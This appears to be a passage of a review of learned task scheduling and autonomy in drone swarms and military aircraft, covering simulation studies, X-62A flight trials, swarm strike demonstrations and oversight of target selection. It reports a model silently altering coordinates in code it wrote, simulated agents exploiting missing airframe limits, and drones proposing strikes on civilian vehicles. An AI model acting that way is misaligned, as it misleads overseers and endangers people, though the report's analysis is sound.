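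The learned scheduler completed every task in four test sets of 50 missions each. The Hungarian method completed at most 96% of tasks, the consensus-based bundle algorithm 85 to 90%, and genetic and particle-swarm methods mostly 71 to 78%. The learned scheduler's average completion time was 25 to 30 time units, compared with about 45 for the Hungarian method, 94 to 125 for the bundle algorithm, and more than 200 for the genetic and particle-swarm methods.

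Part of this performance comes from a hand-written rule. Without it, the drones tend to open too many tasks at once and then wait for partners that are waiting elsewhere. Under the rule, a drone that commits to a task gives up if the group is still incomplete after a set time. That time is 1.5 times the drone's own flight time plus, for each partner it needs, 1.2 times the average gathering time for such tasks. A drone two minutes away from a task for three drones, with an average gathering time of one minute, would wait 5.4 minutes. Removing the rule raised completion time in the nine-drone tests from 24.4 to 39.6, while removing the network's memory of earlier decisions raised it only to 26.2.

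*Heterogeneous AAV Logistics Task Allocation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines learning with coalition formation and gives a written rule even more authority. Aircraft join and leave groups formed around delivery tasks, and one aircraft can divide its payload among several groups. A learned policy replaces the usual formula or random choice in selecting which task an aircraft considers next, with a mask that removes tasks beyond the aircraft's range or past their deadline. The policy only proposes changes, and a fixed rule accepts those that lower the total cost and rejects the rest.

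This rule lets Zhou and colleagues prove that the process stops. Each accepted change lowers the cost, so the process never returns to a grouping it has left, and there are only finitely many groupings. It ends at a grouping that no single aircraft can improve by acting alone. That grouping may not be the best one, since the crossing schedule in the three-drone example was stable in the same sense but was not the best.

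The evidence on schedule quality comes from 1,000 random simulations with teams ranging from 4 aircraft and 10 tasks to 32 aircraft and 80 tasks. New deliveries can appear in mid-flight. In one small mission, a 60 kg pickup appeared 90 seconds after the start, and the scheduler redirected all four aircraft, which could carry 30, 10, 10 and 10 kg. Each schedule received a penalty score, a weighted sum of unmet demand, lateness and operating expense, with weights that put completing tasks first. With 32 aircraft, the learned scheduler's average penalty was 39.76% below that of the same coalition method guided by a formula, though this does not mean that deliveries were 40% faster. A distributed genetic algorithm, an auction-like protocol and random proposals all did worse than the formula. The gain seems to come from sending high-capacity aircraft to heavy loads, for which the formula tended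 to gather many low-capacity ones.

Some missions consist of tasks that depend on each other, such as a wide survey whose results determine what to inspect next. *Towards Efficient Low Altitude Sensing* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulates five drones with one to six such tasks. A learned policy assigns the tasks, chooses which radio links to keep and decides how to split the processing of the collected data among the drones. An optimisation program then sets bandwidth and transmission power. A fixed controller steers the drones, and a written safety rule keeps them a minimum distance apart. The learned method finished sooner and completed more tasks than a greedy rule and four reduced versions of itself, and its advantage grew as the dependencies between tasks became denser.

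Learned schedulers do not outperform other methods on every measure. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Efficient Task Scheduling* (2025) uses Q-learning to allocate tasks in a loosely coordinated swarm. Compared with a genetic algorithm, particle swarm optimisation and two simple rules, the scheduler cut completion time by 18% in the best case and spread the work more evenly. But it used more energy than the genetic and particle-swarm methods. A rescue team might accept the extra energy use for faster completion, while a patrol that must stay in the air for as long as possible probably would not.

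Combat studies also delegate the choice of which aircraft takes which task. The Air Force Engineering University paper reviews one in which Dai and colleagues compared a learned scheduler with an auction and another non-learning method on missions to find and destroy targets. They evaluated the assignments by travel cost, which does not measure whether the targets were the right ones.

### Policies that steer

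Some policies never output a schedule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler, 2026) simulates drones that collect readings from ground sensors, which transmit automatically when a drone comes within 20 metres horizontally. The policy sets only each drone's direction and speed (layer 7), and these movements determine which drone visits which sensor and by what route. A supervisor therefore has no list of assignments to inspect before launch and would have to infer the plan from the movements.

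The team earns 10 points for each newly read sensor. In any step without a new reading, it loses points equal to the fraction of sensors still unread, so with 9 of 12 sensors left it loses 0.75 points. Each drone receives the relative positions of the nearest unread sensors and the nearest teammates. The network ignores empty entries, so one policy can serve teams of different sizes. On average, the policy finished missions faster than a simpler network trained by the same method.

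The policy also kept working after drones dropped out permanently. Including such losses in training gave no consistent benefit, probably because a team that has lost a drone looks like a smaller team to the remaining drones, and the policy had already trained with smaller teams. But when the Air Force Engineering University researchers raised the probability of drone failure to 0.5 in their fifteen-drone tests, the share of tasks completed fell from 100% to 91%, and completion time rose from 25 to 37.

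Combining several layers in one policy can make training harder. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Delivery Drone-Based Participatory Sensing in Dynamic Environments* (2026), most learned methods for delivery drones that also collect data use a single policy for sensing and routing, which gives it so many options that training becomes unstable.

### Larger teams

Li and Li (2026), in *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks*, tested how well learning scales from 10 drones on a 25-point grid to 26 drones on a 64-point grid. The tasks resemble wind-turbine inspections. Each task takes one to five steps, and several drones can share it. At every step, each drone's own network chooses whether to move to a neighbouring point, hover or work, so the policy determines both schedules and routes. A mission succeeds only if the team finishes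 every task and every drone has enough battery to get home. The simulator assumes that the drones avoid collisions by themselves.

The success rate stayed close to 100% at every grid size when each drone was rewarded for its own contribution. When all drones shared one reward, as in the authors' previous model, the rate fell sharply on the larger grids and training failed to find a workable policy. This is the credit-assignment problem again, and having more drones makes it worse.

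Li and Li enlarged the grid and the team together and kept tasks on about 40% of the grid points, the density at which their method had worked best. At that density, a drone that wanders at random soon finds a task and collects a reward. With fewer tasks on the grid, the drones learned more slowly and succeeded less often. A search for one missing person over a wide area is a much sparser problem, so the result does not apply to it.

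Persson, Lidman and colleagues (2025), of the Swedish defence company Saab and the Swedish Defence Research Agency, found clearer limits. *Dynamic one-time delivery of critical data by small and sparse UAV swarms* simulates drones that must bring a package of data to a base but are too far apart to form a chain of radio links, so they have to carry it part of the way and pass it on. The policy sets each drone's movement and the direction of its antenna, which in effect determines which drones take part, in what order they receive the data and where each handover happens.

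The researchers wrote a strong rule-based method for comparison. It limits how each drone may move, which fixes the order of the handovers, and then uses a standard shortest-path algorithm to choose the best chain. Two widely used learning methods performed about as well with few drones but did worse as the number grew, and the largest team had only nine. All the drones shared one reward, which included a penalty for every drone's movement. The researchers did not try individual penalties, so the shared reward may explain some of the drop in performance.

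### A foundation model that chooses the sites

The studies above use learning to assign a given set of tasks. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) uses learning to choose the tasks instead. An operator types one sentence, for example that one of the houses may be on fire. A foundation model (a large general-purpose model, here one that works with both text and images) marks up to 15 places to inspect on an older map of the area. The system shows these places to the operator and sends out the drones. A smaller model then scores the camera images, one for every 16 metres of flight, and reports those that probably show the incident.

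The foundation model writes short programs to run the mission, but a fixed tool allocates the routes. The tool starts with the site farthest from the base and assigns each site to the drone whose round trip would be shortest with that site added. Each drone then flies to the nearest of its remaining sites. In a prototype, the model wrote the allocation code itself. One model silently changed the scale of the coordinates, which shifted every route, so the researchers replaced the model's code with the fixed tool. The system therefore uses a learned model for layer 3 (which sites to inspect) and a written rule for layer 4 (route allocation).

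The swarm located the incident in 244 of 255 simulated missions (95.7%). The missions covered house fires, wildfires, vehicle collisions and oil spills, and the researchers planned them with three commercial models that did about equally well. Vehicle collisions were hardest, with 4 failures in 15 missions. In five of the 11 total failures, the planning model had marked no place near the incident, so no drone flew over it. In the other six, a drone passed over the incident but the image model did not report it. The operator could in principle have caught a missing place before launch, when the system displayed the plan, but could not have checked images that the software never reported.

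The 255 missions used only 45 different maps because the researchers reused the 30 fire maps with different team sizes and models. They also chose the image model's questions and thresholds using the same maps they tested on. The success rate would probably be lower in a new area.

Who supplies the task list also matters in other designs. *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a search-and-rescue system in which an auction rule allocates tasks. The operator supplies some of the tasks, and the swarm adds others that it discovers in flight. Even if every drone followed the auction exactly, the swarm could spend much of its time on tasks the operator did not order.

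### Why extra drones soon stop helping

Sautenkov and colleagues flew the 30 fire maps with one to five drones and found that average flight time closely followed a simple formula, where *N* is the number of drones:

*T*(*N*) = 332 + 174/*N* seconds

The drones can divide the 174 seconds of work among themselves. The 332 seconds are mostly the flight from the base to the area and back, which every drone must make however the team divides the sites. Adding an *N*th drone saves 174/(*N* × (*N* − 1)) seconds, an amount that shrinks quickly as *N* grows.

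| Drones | Flight time from the formula (seconds) | Saved by the last drone added (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 506.0 | |
| 2 | 419.0 | 87.0 |
| 3 | 390.0 | 29.0 |
| 4 | 375.5 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 366.8 | 8.7 |
| 10 (beyond the tested range) | 349.4 | 1.9 |

The measured flight time fell from 505 seconds with one drone to 363 with five. Adding a second drone achieves half of the maximum time saving from extra drones, and using five achieves 80%. An unlimited number could not bring the flight below 332 seconds, so the largest possible speed-up is 506/332, or about 1.52.

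Planning and image analysis took about 140 seconds plus 6.7 seconds per drone. Adding the flight time gives a total of 472 + 174/*N* + 6.7*N* seconds for *N* drones, which is lowest at about five drones. The data are compatible with anything from 0.8 to 12 seconds per drone, so the minimum could be anywhere from four to fifteen drones. In the tests, the differences in total time beyond two drones were not statistically significant. On real aircraft, some of the image analysis would overlap with the flight.

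The formula depends on the job. Sautenkov and colleagues calculated that photographing each whole map in strips would take one drone 2,432 seconds and five drones 719, which makes five drones 3.4 times as fast as one. A formula of the same form that fits those two figures is about 291 + 2,141/*N*. The fixed part is similar, as expected if it is mostly travel between the base and the area, but the part divided among the drones is twelve times as large. Large swarms therefore make more sense for covering wide areas than for checking a dozen chosen places, and a base closer to the area would help in both cases.

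### Weak baselines

Persson and colleagues criticise earlier work on learned relay drones for comparing new methods mostly with the versions they were built from, which may be unreliable. The same criticism applies to several studies here. Li and Li compare their method only with their own earlier model, and Lamenza and colleagues compare theirs only with a simpler network. Of the five baselines of Lei and colleagues, two use the learned method's own task assignment and change only how the drones share the data processing, two are learned networks with parts replaced, and the fifth is a greedy rule, the only baseline that does not learn.

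Five drones can divide six tasks in 5⁶ = 15,625 ways, so a computer could have tried every assignment, at least with a fixed rule for the radio links and the data processing. That would have shown how far the learned assignment was from the best possible one.

The Air Force Engineering University study has five non-learning baselines, which is better. But the Hungarian method is poorly suited to these tasks, which require groups of drones and sequences of visits. The genetic and particle-swarm methods had completion times eight times as long, which suggests that they were also badly matched to the problem or poorly tuned. The paper dismisses exact solvers as too slow for use in flight, but a benchmark can run overnight, and even a solver stopped before it finishes gives a lower bound on completion time.

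The paper's fifteen-drone tests show that the learned schedules were not optimal. Always taking the network's top choice gave an average completion time of 25.6. Sampling 20 options from the same network at each step and keeping the best one reduced the average by about 10%, to 22.9, but required much more computation.

### Rewards chosen by the authors

A learned result can depend heavily on one number in the reward. In the Air Force Engineering University study, training tries to keep a score low, and each task whose group lacks a required skill adds a fixed penalty to that score. With a penalty of 10, the nine-drone team completed all its tasks in 24.4 time units. With a penalty of 15, it completed 82% and took 111, and with a penalty of 5, it completed 97% and took 68. The paper describes the method as robust to its settings, which is fair for the three other settings it varied, where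 completion time stayed between 24 and 29, but not for the penalty. A commander would expect a higher penalty to reduce failures and could not have predicted from its meaning that raising it would increase them.

Persson and colleagues had to set the reward for delivering the data high enough to offset the penalty for flying, because otherwise the best policy would have been for every drone to stay where it was. They calculated the amount from the penalty their rule-based method would incur from an unfavourable starting position. In *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity*, the reward function gives points for newly seen ground and subtracts points for duplicated effort and for each pair of drones that are too close together. If the weights for ground and closeness were equal, one pair flying too close would cancel out one new patch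 of ground. Lei and colleagues instead make spacing a hard limit that their controller enforces.

### Perfect radios and familiar missions

Most of these simulations assume that the drones always know what the others are doing. In the Air Force Engineering University study, each drone broadcasts its choices over a link that reaches all the others. Zhou and colleagues and Lamenza and colleagues assume reliable communication, and Li and Li give every drone the positions, actions and battery levels of the whole team. Persson and colleagues simulate limited radio range for the package, but each drone still knows where all the others are. These schedulers are called "decentralised" because no central computer assigns tasks, but they depend heavily on radio communication. If a broadcast fails to arrive, two drones may fly to the same site, or one may wait for a partner that has gone elsewhere.

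*Latent Semantic State Estimation* treats missing messages as the main problem. Lei and colleagues also model the speed of each radio link and penalise plans that split the network.

The test missions also resemble the training missions, because the same generator usually produces both. *Flying by Inference* (2026) lists performance on unfamiliar missions and the difficulty of interpreting what a network does as open problems for learned swarm control. *Large-Scale UAV Swarm Coordination for Sensing and Communication*, a 2026 survey by Zha, Ren and colleagues, names better simulators and more varied public datasets among the field's main needs. Without shared test missions, readers cannot tell whether a 39.76% saving in one paper is a better result than an 18% saving in another.

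### No person in the simulation

None of these studies simulates a person who approves, delays or refuses a decision. This matters most when time is short. The four aircraft that Zhou and colleagues' scheduler redirected to the 60 kg pickup had 50 seconds to get there. If an operator had taken 20 seconds to approve the change, the aircraft might have missed the deadline, which would have raised the schedule's cost. The published savings therefore apply to a swarm that runs its schedule without waiting for approval.

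Sautenkov and colleagues did not involve human participants either, and they describe all their statements about operators as hypotheses. A typical mission produced 37 reported images that an operator would have to check. In the wildfire missions, a median of 43% of the reported images did not show the fire. Checking 37 images at five seconds each would take about three minutes, longer than the 142 seconds of flight time saved by using five drones instead of one.

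### The studies by decision layer

The table below omits layers 1 and 2 because the researchers or the operator's request set each mission's purpose, and none of these missions involved force. "Input" means that the decision was given as part of the mission. "Simplified" means that the simulator avoids the problem with an assumption, such as straight flights at constant speed. A dash marks a layer that the study does not address.

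| Study | 3. Object or site | 4. Task scheduling | 5. Routes | 6. Spacing | 7. Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Efficient Task Scheduling* | Input | Learned | – | – | – |
| *Distributed Task Allocation Algorithm for Heterogeneous UAVs Based on Reinforcement Learning* | Input | Learned, with a written time limit on waiting | Simplified | – | Simplified |
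| Zhou and colleagues | Input | Learned proposals that a written rule accepts or rejects | Written planner | – | – |
| Lei and colleagues | Input | Learned | Simplified | Written rule | Fixed controller |
| Li and Li | Input | Learned | Learned, on a grid | Simplified | Simplified |
| Lamenza and colleagues | Input | Follows from learned steering | Follows from learned steering | – | Learned, with simplified flight |
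| Persson and colleagues | Input | Follows from learned steering | Follows from learned steering | – | Learned, with simplified flight |
| Sautenkov and colleagues | Foundation model, shown to the operator | Written rule | Written rule | – | Simplified |

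## Flight trials of learned and swarming aircraft

Press accounts use "AI" both for software that flies one aircraft and for software that coordinates several, but the public evidence of learning is much better for single aircraft. Learned policies have flown a full-size fighter since 2022, and their developers have roughly described the training. Drone swarms have flown in many military trials, but the organisations behind the main 2026 trials have not disclosed using a learned scheduler.

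### The X-62A, 2022 to 2023

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 fighter modified so that software can make it handle like other aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School operates it from Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it for Air Combat Evolution, a programme begun in 2019 to develop software for dogfights (air combat within visual range).

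The programme started in simulators, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In August 2020, agents from several developers (here, an agent is a policy that controls one aircraft) fought each other in simulated F-16s, and the winning agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. The agent won all five fights against the pilot, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024).

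The agents learned by reinforcement learning, not from records of human dogfights. The developers ran "billions" of simulations and rewarded good decisions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. In *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI, one of the developers, mentions millions of simulated dogfights a day against increasingly capable opponents.

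The early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so an agent could win with manoeuvres that would break a real jet. The developers added airframe limits before the first flight. The three-drone schedule also lacked a necessary limit when its reward left out the area that drone C should avoid.

The agents flew the real aircraft in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, some with agents from DARPA's programme and some with its own. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied DARPA's agents. The agents used simulated weapons against simulated adversaries, and a safety pilot on board could take control. DARPA had planned an intermediate stage with smaller aircraft but skipped it, which saved a year or more.

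In September 2023 the X-62A spent two weeks flying against an F-16 with a human pilot. The agents began with defensive flying and moved on to attacks, including nose-to-nose passes and fights that the X-62A started at a disadvantage. According to the Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds.

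The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, so the flights tested successive versions of the system. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that all 21 flights came before the dogfights, but Defense News counts the dogfights among them.

Two pilots sat in the cockpit. They switched between agents, watched the systems and could disengage the AI by a means that did not depend on it. They never had to disengage it during the dogfights, which is a good record but a short one. Even if every flight had carried a 13% chance of the pilots needing to disengage the AI, there would be about a one in twenty chance that they would not need to in 21 flights.

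The officials did not reveal who won. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, cited classification and said the purpose was to show that the team could test such agents safely. Shield AI has published the standard it expected agents to meet before live flight, which included winning more than 90% of the fights they started on the offensive, but it has not published their results in live flight.

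The agents controlled steering (layer 7) and, in effect, the short-term path (layer 5). People chose the agent, the opponent and the starting positions for the practice combat. There was no task scheduling because software controlled only one aircraft.

### Where flight differed from the simulator

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how a policy behaves in the simulator and in the world. It arises partly because training fits the policy to the simulator, including its errors. For example, a simulator might leave out a delay of a tenth of a second between a command and the aircraft's response. Two jets approaching each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour close 176 feet in that time, so an agent that had learned to turn away at the last safe moment would turn 176 feet too late.

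After the December 2022 flights, Hefron acknowledged "some differences compared to simulation-based results" and called them expected but did not describe them. Shield AI is more specific, reporting that pilots found the agent's approach to the other aircraft too aggressive and suggested a rule of thumb tying approach speed to distance. Its engineers built the rule into training, and the company says it saw immediate improvements in precision and safety.

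Shield AI offers this as an example of the gap, but the simulator's physics may not have been the cause. An agent can also become too aggressive because its reward counts successful shots but not how safe the approach feels to a pilot. Pilots' complaints can help correct that, but a more accurate simulator would not. The pilots also had firm limits for stopping a fight, such as a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. The closest reported pass was at 2,000 feet.

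Not all reports describe a loss of performance. In 2024, agents developed by Lockheed Martin flew L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa. According to the company, the professor in charge said that the complete system "performed even better in live flight than in simulation". Neither this report nor the less favourable ones include a measurement. A more informative report would compare one agent's results in the simulator and in the air from the same starting positions.

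### Learned pilots in 2025 and 2026

Have Remy, a 2025 project of the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin, tested one way to narrow the gap in agents that had to evade simulated missiles. According to Aerospace America, the engineers trained the agents in simplified simulators whose properties varied at random, a technique called domain randomisation. For the delayed response, an agent might train with delays from zero to a quarter of a second, so it would have practised with the real delay if that delay falls within the range. The method can't prepare an agent for an effect that nobody thought to vary.

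Lockheed Martin produced dozens of agents, and the best moved on to more realistic simulators. At least five reached the final stage, which consisted of about six live flights in autumn 2025. The crew took off manually, chose a scenario and an agent on a tablet, and pressed "go". They took back control once the agent dodged the missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded its safety limits. The participants' accounts do not include the number of runs that ended because the aircraft exceeded those limits, which would be a useful measure of safety.

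Most, but not all, of the manoeuvres were familiar to the pilots. In one run the agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away, so the crew floated out of their seats. Even a safe, effective manoeuvre can be hard to supervise, because a pilot who does not recognise it has little time to decide whether it is a malfunction.

Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that the flights covered over 100 test points and claims "robust sim-to-real transfer". The participants also agreed that the method worked, but they judged it by whether the agents coped with the move to real flight, not by how many missiles they evaded, because some scenarios made evasion impossible. The engineers also tested software that monitors whether an agent behaves in the air as it did in simulation, and they could send revised agents to the aircraft within hours. With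 updates that fast, most testing of a new version has to happen in the simulator.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a test pilot, lists what the X-62A evidence did not include: real sensors, contested conditions, uncooperative opponents, and missions other than air combat. A later project, HAVE HEAT, used a real sensor. In April 2026, an infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked a real T-38 jet and passed the data to an AI agent, which steered towards the jet. The aircraft made 27 such intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026).

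Integration and ground tests took three months, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Lockheed Martin does not name the training method there, but it credits Supermassive, the simulation engine used to train the Have Remy agents, so reinforcement learning is likely. The flight planners had already chosen the T-38 as the target, so the agent controlled how to reach it but not which aircraft to pursue.

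The Air Force plans to buy more than a thousand Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that would accompany crewed fighters. The X-62A's safety record depended on pilots who sat in the aircraft and could disengage the agent. An uncrewed jet needs either a radio link to a person who can do this or software that does it. In September 2024 the X-62A flew with such software, a form of run-time assurance that kept the aircraft within its limits even when a human pilot tried to exceed them. The software passed all 14 test points in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026).

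### Swarm trials

DARPA's OFFSET exercises put large drone swarms under single commanders several years ago. In newer trials, software makes some of the decisions and people still make the rest. Where developers mention a learned component, it usually handles recognition or language.

| Trial | Aircraft | People decided | Software decided | Learned part disclosed | Learned scheduler disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
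| British test bed, 2026 | 8 | Tasks for the group | Coordination within the group | None | No |
| Auterion, Maryland, 2026 | 5 | The target and five aim points | The last 200 metres of flight | Computer vision, with no details of the method | No |
| ALMA, Sweden, 2026 | 1 | Mission limits and the start | Ranking and choice of target, route, steering | Object recognition | No |
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, 2026 | Mixed fleets | Orders in plain language | Translation of orders into tasks | Language model in at least two bids | No |

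Soldiers now fly the British test bed themselves. Saab's BlueBear and a group of British companies led by the American contractor Applied Intuition built competing versions of Dstl's approach, which it calls "collective control". The trials were meant to show whether the swarm could complete representative battlefield tasks, and the army is particularly interested in reconnaissance. Further experiments are due in 2026 and 2027.

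Neither version has a public description of how it divides tasks. With eight drones and eight sites, a learned scheduler might add little, because the Hungarian method finds the best of the 40,320 possible pairings almost instantly. Learning would be more useful if the tasks came in sequences, needed several drones at once or changed in mid-flight, but Dstl has not said whether they did.

### Auterion and the last 200 metres

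Auterion, a drone software company, demonstrated a five-drone attack on a Cold War tank it had bought online and placed on a farm in Maryland. The most detailed public account is InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of a Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson. On a handheld screen, the operator enlarged the picture from the lead drone's camera, selected five patches of pixels on the tank and pressed a single button. Each drone then flew about 200 metres to its own patch under terminal guidance, which is onboard steering towards a chosen point in the last seconds of flight. The drones could follow the tank if it moved. They carried chalk instead of explosives and hit the tank one after another.

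The operator thus made the decisions on layers 2 and 3 in unusual detail, down to the part of the vehicle each drone would hit. Software took over the steering. The only scheduling left was to match five drones with five points and time their arrival, which a written rule can do.

Auterion has delegated more decisions to its swarm software, Nemyx, in other demonstrations. In Munich in December 2025, Nemyx directed eight short-range drones and two fixed-wing aircraft. People set the target and Nemyx handled "timing and target allocation", according to Resilience Media's *Auterion demonstrates a multi-manufacturer drone strike under real conditions*. The drones came from three manufacturers, according to Janes, so the software had to coordinate aircraft that had not been designed to work together.

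At Camp Blanding in Florida on 13 January 2026, one operator sent three drones carrying live explosives against three separate targets. Soha's *Một người Mỹ điều khiển 3 UAV tấn công cùng lúc*, a Vietnamese report on Auterion's press release, says the operator designated the targets and authorised the attack, while the software handled navigation, coordination and the final approach. The reports credit the software with allocating targets only in Munich, and neither says whether the software was trained or hand-coded.

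Large purchases now include drones that divide the work in the same way, with a person choosing the target and the drone flying the last part of the flight. In 2026 the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from the American company Neros. The company told Military Times that its winning design has a function that lets the drone "fly itself to an operator-selected target" (*Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*, 2026). That function takes over layer 7 for one aircraft and does not make a group of them a swarm.

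Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Bloomberg that a human commander always checks a target found by software before a drone may strike it. He also said that the technology can already run the whole process without a person, and that whether to allow this is a political decision. The commander's check is therefore a procedure that the customer can drop without stopping the drone from working.

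### White pickups

Auterion is one of 27 companies in Swarm Forge, a Pentagon programme that tests autonomous swarms in repeated trials. In the June 2026 trial, drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some drones, from companies the Pentagon did not name, proposed attacking white civilian Chevrolet pickups parked outside the designated area. Human commanders rejected the proposals. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the drones had probably fallen back on earlier training, in which they learned to identify white Toyota Hilux trucks in a desert.

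The learned recognition failed under new conditions, a problem much like the gap between a simulator and real flight. A written rule that discards every object outside the designated area would have removed the pickups from the list, whatever the recognition software had learned. The public account does not make clear whether the drones had no such rule or had one that did not work, for instance because they misjudged where the vehicles were.

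The same official described the people in these trials as "over" the loop, a position between in and out of it, where drones can find and attack a target autonomously but a commander confirms the choice. If a drone cannot strike until the commander confirms, a human is in the loop for layers 2 and 3. In the June trial, that confirmation stopped the mistake, which is evidence for keeping it. But the commanders were evaluating new systems and expected errors, so the trial does not show how reliably a tired operator with dozens of proposals would catch a mistake.

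### The Swedish drone that chose its target

In January 2026, a drone in Sweden searched an area, ranked the objects it found and attacked the highest-ranked one, an armoured engineering vehicle. The drone is a loitering munition, which can circle over an area before it strikes. The test was part of ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition), a programme of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors, and the Swedish start-up Scaleout supplied the AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone spent about 200 seconds on reconnaissance and finished the mission in under 320 seconds, without radio communication.

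People started the mission with a button press, having set parameters that directed the drone to engage an armoured engineering vehicle. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone also relied on a human-drawn map. A pilot stood by to take over but did not have to. People thus settled layers 1 and 2 before launch and narrowed layer 3 to a type of vehicle, and the drone chose the individual object.

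Learning probably played a smaller part in that choice than headlines about AI suggest. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes the company's system in a test at Karlskoga, which Tom's Hardware treats as a separate demonstration. A learned model recognised objects in the camera image. A written formula then gave each object a weighted score, and the drone flew to the highest-scoring one, steered by an ordinary autopilot formula. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* also refers to onboard "prioritization logic" for the ALMA drone, which is consistent with a written ranking, although the company has not published the formula.

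A written ranking is easier to inspect than a learned one, but its result still depends on the recognition model. Suppose a rescue drone multiplies a fixed priority, 10 for a person and 6 for a car, by the model's confidence in its label. If fog or snow makes a person harder to recognise and the model is only 50% confident, the person scores 5.0, while a car recognised with 90% confidence scores 5.4. The drone then goes to the car first, even though the written priorities rank people above cars.

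Scaleout's platform can also retrain the recognition model on data from the field and send the new version to whole swarms "without manual intervention". The platform records every version, but a test result applies only to the version that flew in the test. An automatic update can change what the drone recognises without changing the ranking or the limits that people approved.

The standby pilot could presumably intervene only over a radio link, but the system's main selling point is that it works without one. Where jamming cuts the link, nobody can stop the drone after launch. The pilot's presence at the test is therefore weak evidence about supervision in the conditions the drone was built for.

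The ALMA drone flew alone, so its flight involved no swarming or scheduling. Scaleout describes drones that divide search areas and hand targets to one another as "the logical next step". NATO's involvement is limited to 100,000 euros in development funding, plus training and access to test sites, for one of Scaleout's projects. Tom's Hardware found no procurement order from NATO.

### The Orchestrator and orders in plain language

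The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, opened the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge on 13 January 2026 and expected to award up to $100 million. The competition has increasingly difficult rounds, with live tests, and companies that fail to complete a round drop out. Evaluators assess whether the software reduces operators' workload and how well it connects different vehicles, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. The Pentagon plans to publish the results after the competition ends, so it gave no test scores when it announced progress in November 2026.

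The goal is to replace menus and programming with ordinary language. A commander would state the desired effects, limits, timing and priorities by voice, text or touch, and the software would turn them into tasks for the vehicles. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) reports that at least two successful submissions used an open-source OpenAI model for this translation. People familiar with the matter said the model would not operate the swarm or have any authority over weapons or targets. In one bid, separate "orchestration" software from Noda AI would control the drones.

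Translation alone can still affect layer 1. Suppose a commander orders the drones to search north of the river until six o'clock and to stay away from the hospital. If the translation omits the limit about the hospital, the drones would follow their instructions exactly and fly over it. An operator could catch the error if the software displayed the translated order before launch. The Defense Innovation Unit wants operators to keep a clear grasp of what the system is doing and why, which would cover this case if the display includes the limits as well as the tasks.

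A scheduler for a mixed fleet would probably be part of the orchestration software. Newsroom America, whose report closely follows the department's November release, says the evaluation focused on software that works with any type of vehicle, but does not describe how the software assigns tasks. The entrants may use learned schedulers, but nobody has disclosed one.

### Chinese displays

Less technical detail is available about Chinese swarm displays than about any of these trials. The state television report on the swarm of more than 200 drones did not specify which decisions training had shaped, so it did not disclose a learned scheduler either.

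Footage of a mass launch can show how many aircraft took off and how quickly, but not how they coordinate. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* notes that a military swarm, unlike a light show, has to adapt when it loses drones.

Outside observers could check, without access to the code, whether a swarm adapts to losses. The organisers would let them pick several drones at random after launch, order those drones to land, and see whether the rest took over their tasks. Drones on fixed routes would leave gaps. A swarm that closed the gaps would have shown coordination but not necessarily learning, since an ordinary auction algorithm could also reassign the tasks.

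## What is known from combat use

Nearly all the public evidence of autonomous drones in combat comes from the war in Ukraine. This evidence covers software that steers a drone to a target a person chose, software that chooses the target itself, and software that divides an attack among a few drones. None of it shows a scheduler trained by reinforcement learning.

| Case | People decided | Software decided | Basis of the claim |
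|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drone, November 2025 | Attack and target (layers 2 and 3) | Final steering (layer 7) | An expert's published account |
| Russian V2U, 2025 | Attack and search area, before launch | Choice of object, route and steering | Wreckage and Ukrainian intelligence |
| Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Attack and site | Object at the site, steering | Wreckage, stored code, radio silence |
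| Swarmer's software, Ukraine | Attack, and a target or an area | Order and timing of strikes (layer 4) | The company, one officer, journalists |
| Ukrainian drones in Crimea, undated | Not disclosed | Choice of target | A former defence minister |
| Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Disputed | Disputed | An unconfirmed press report |

### Steering after the link fails

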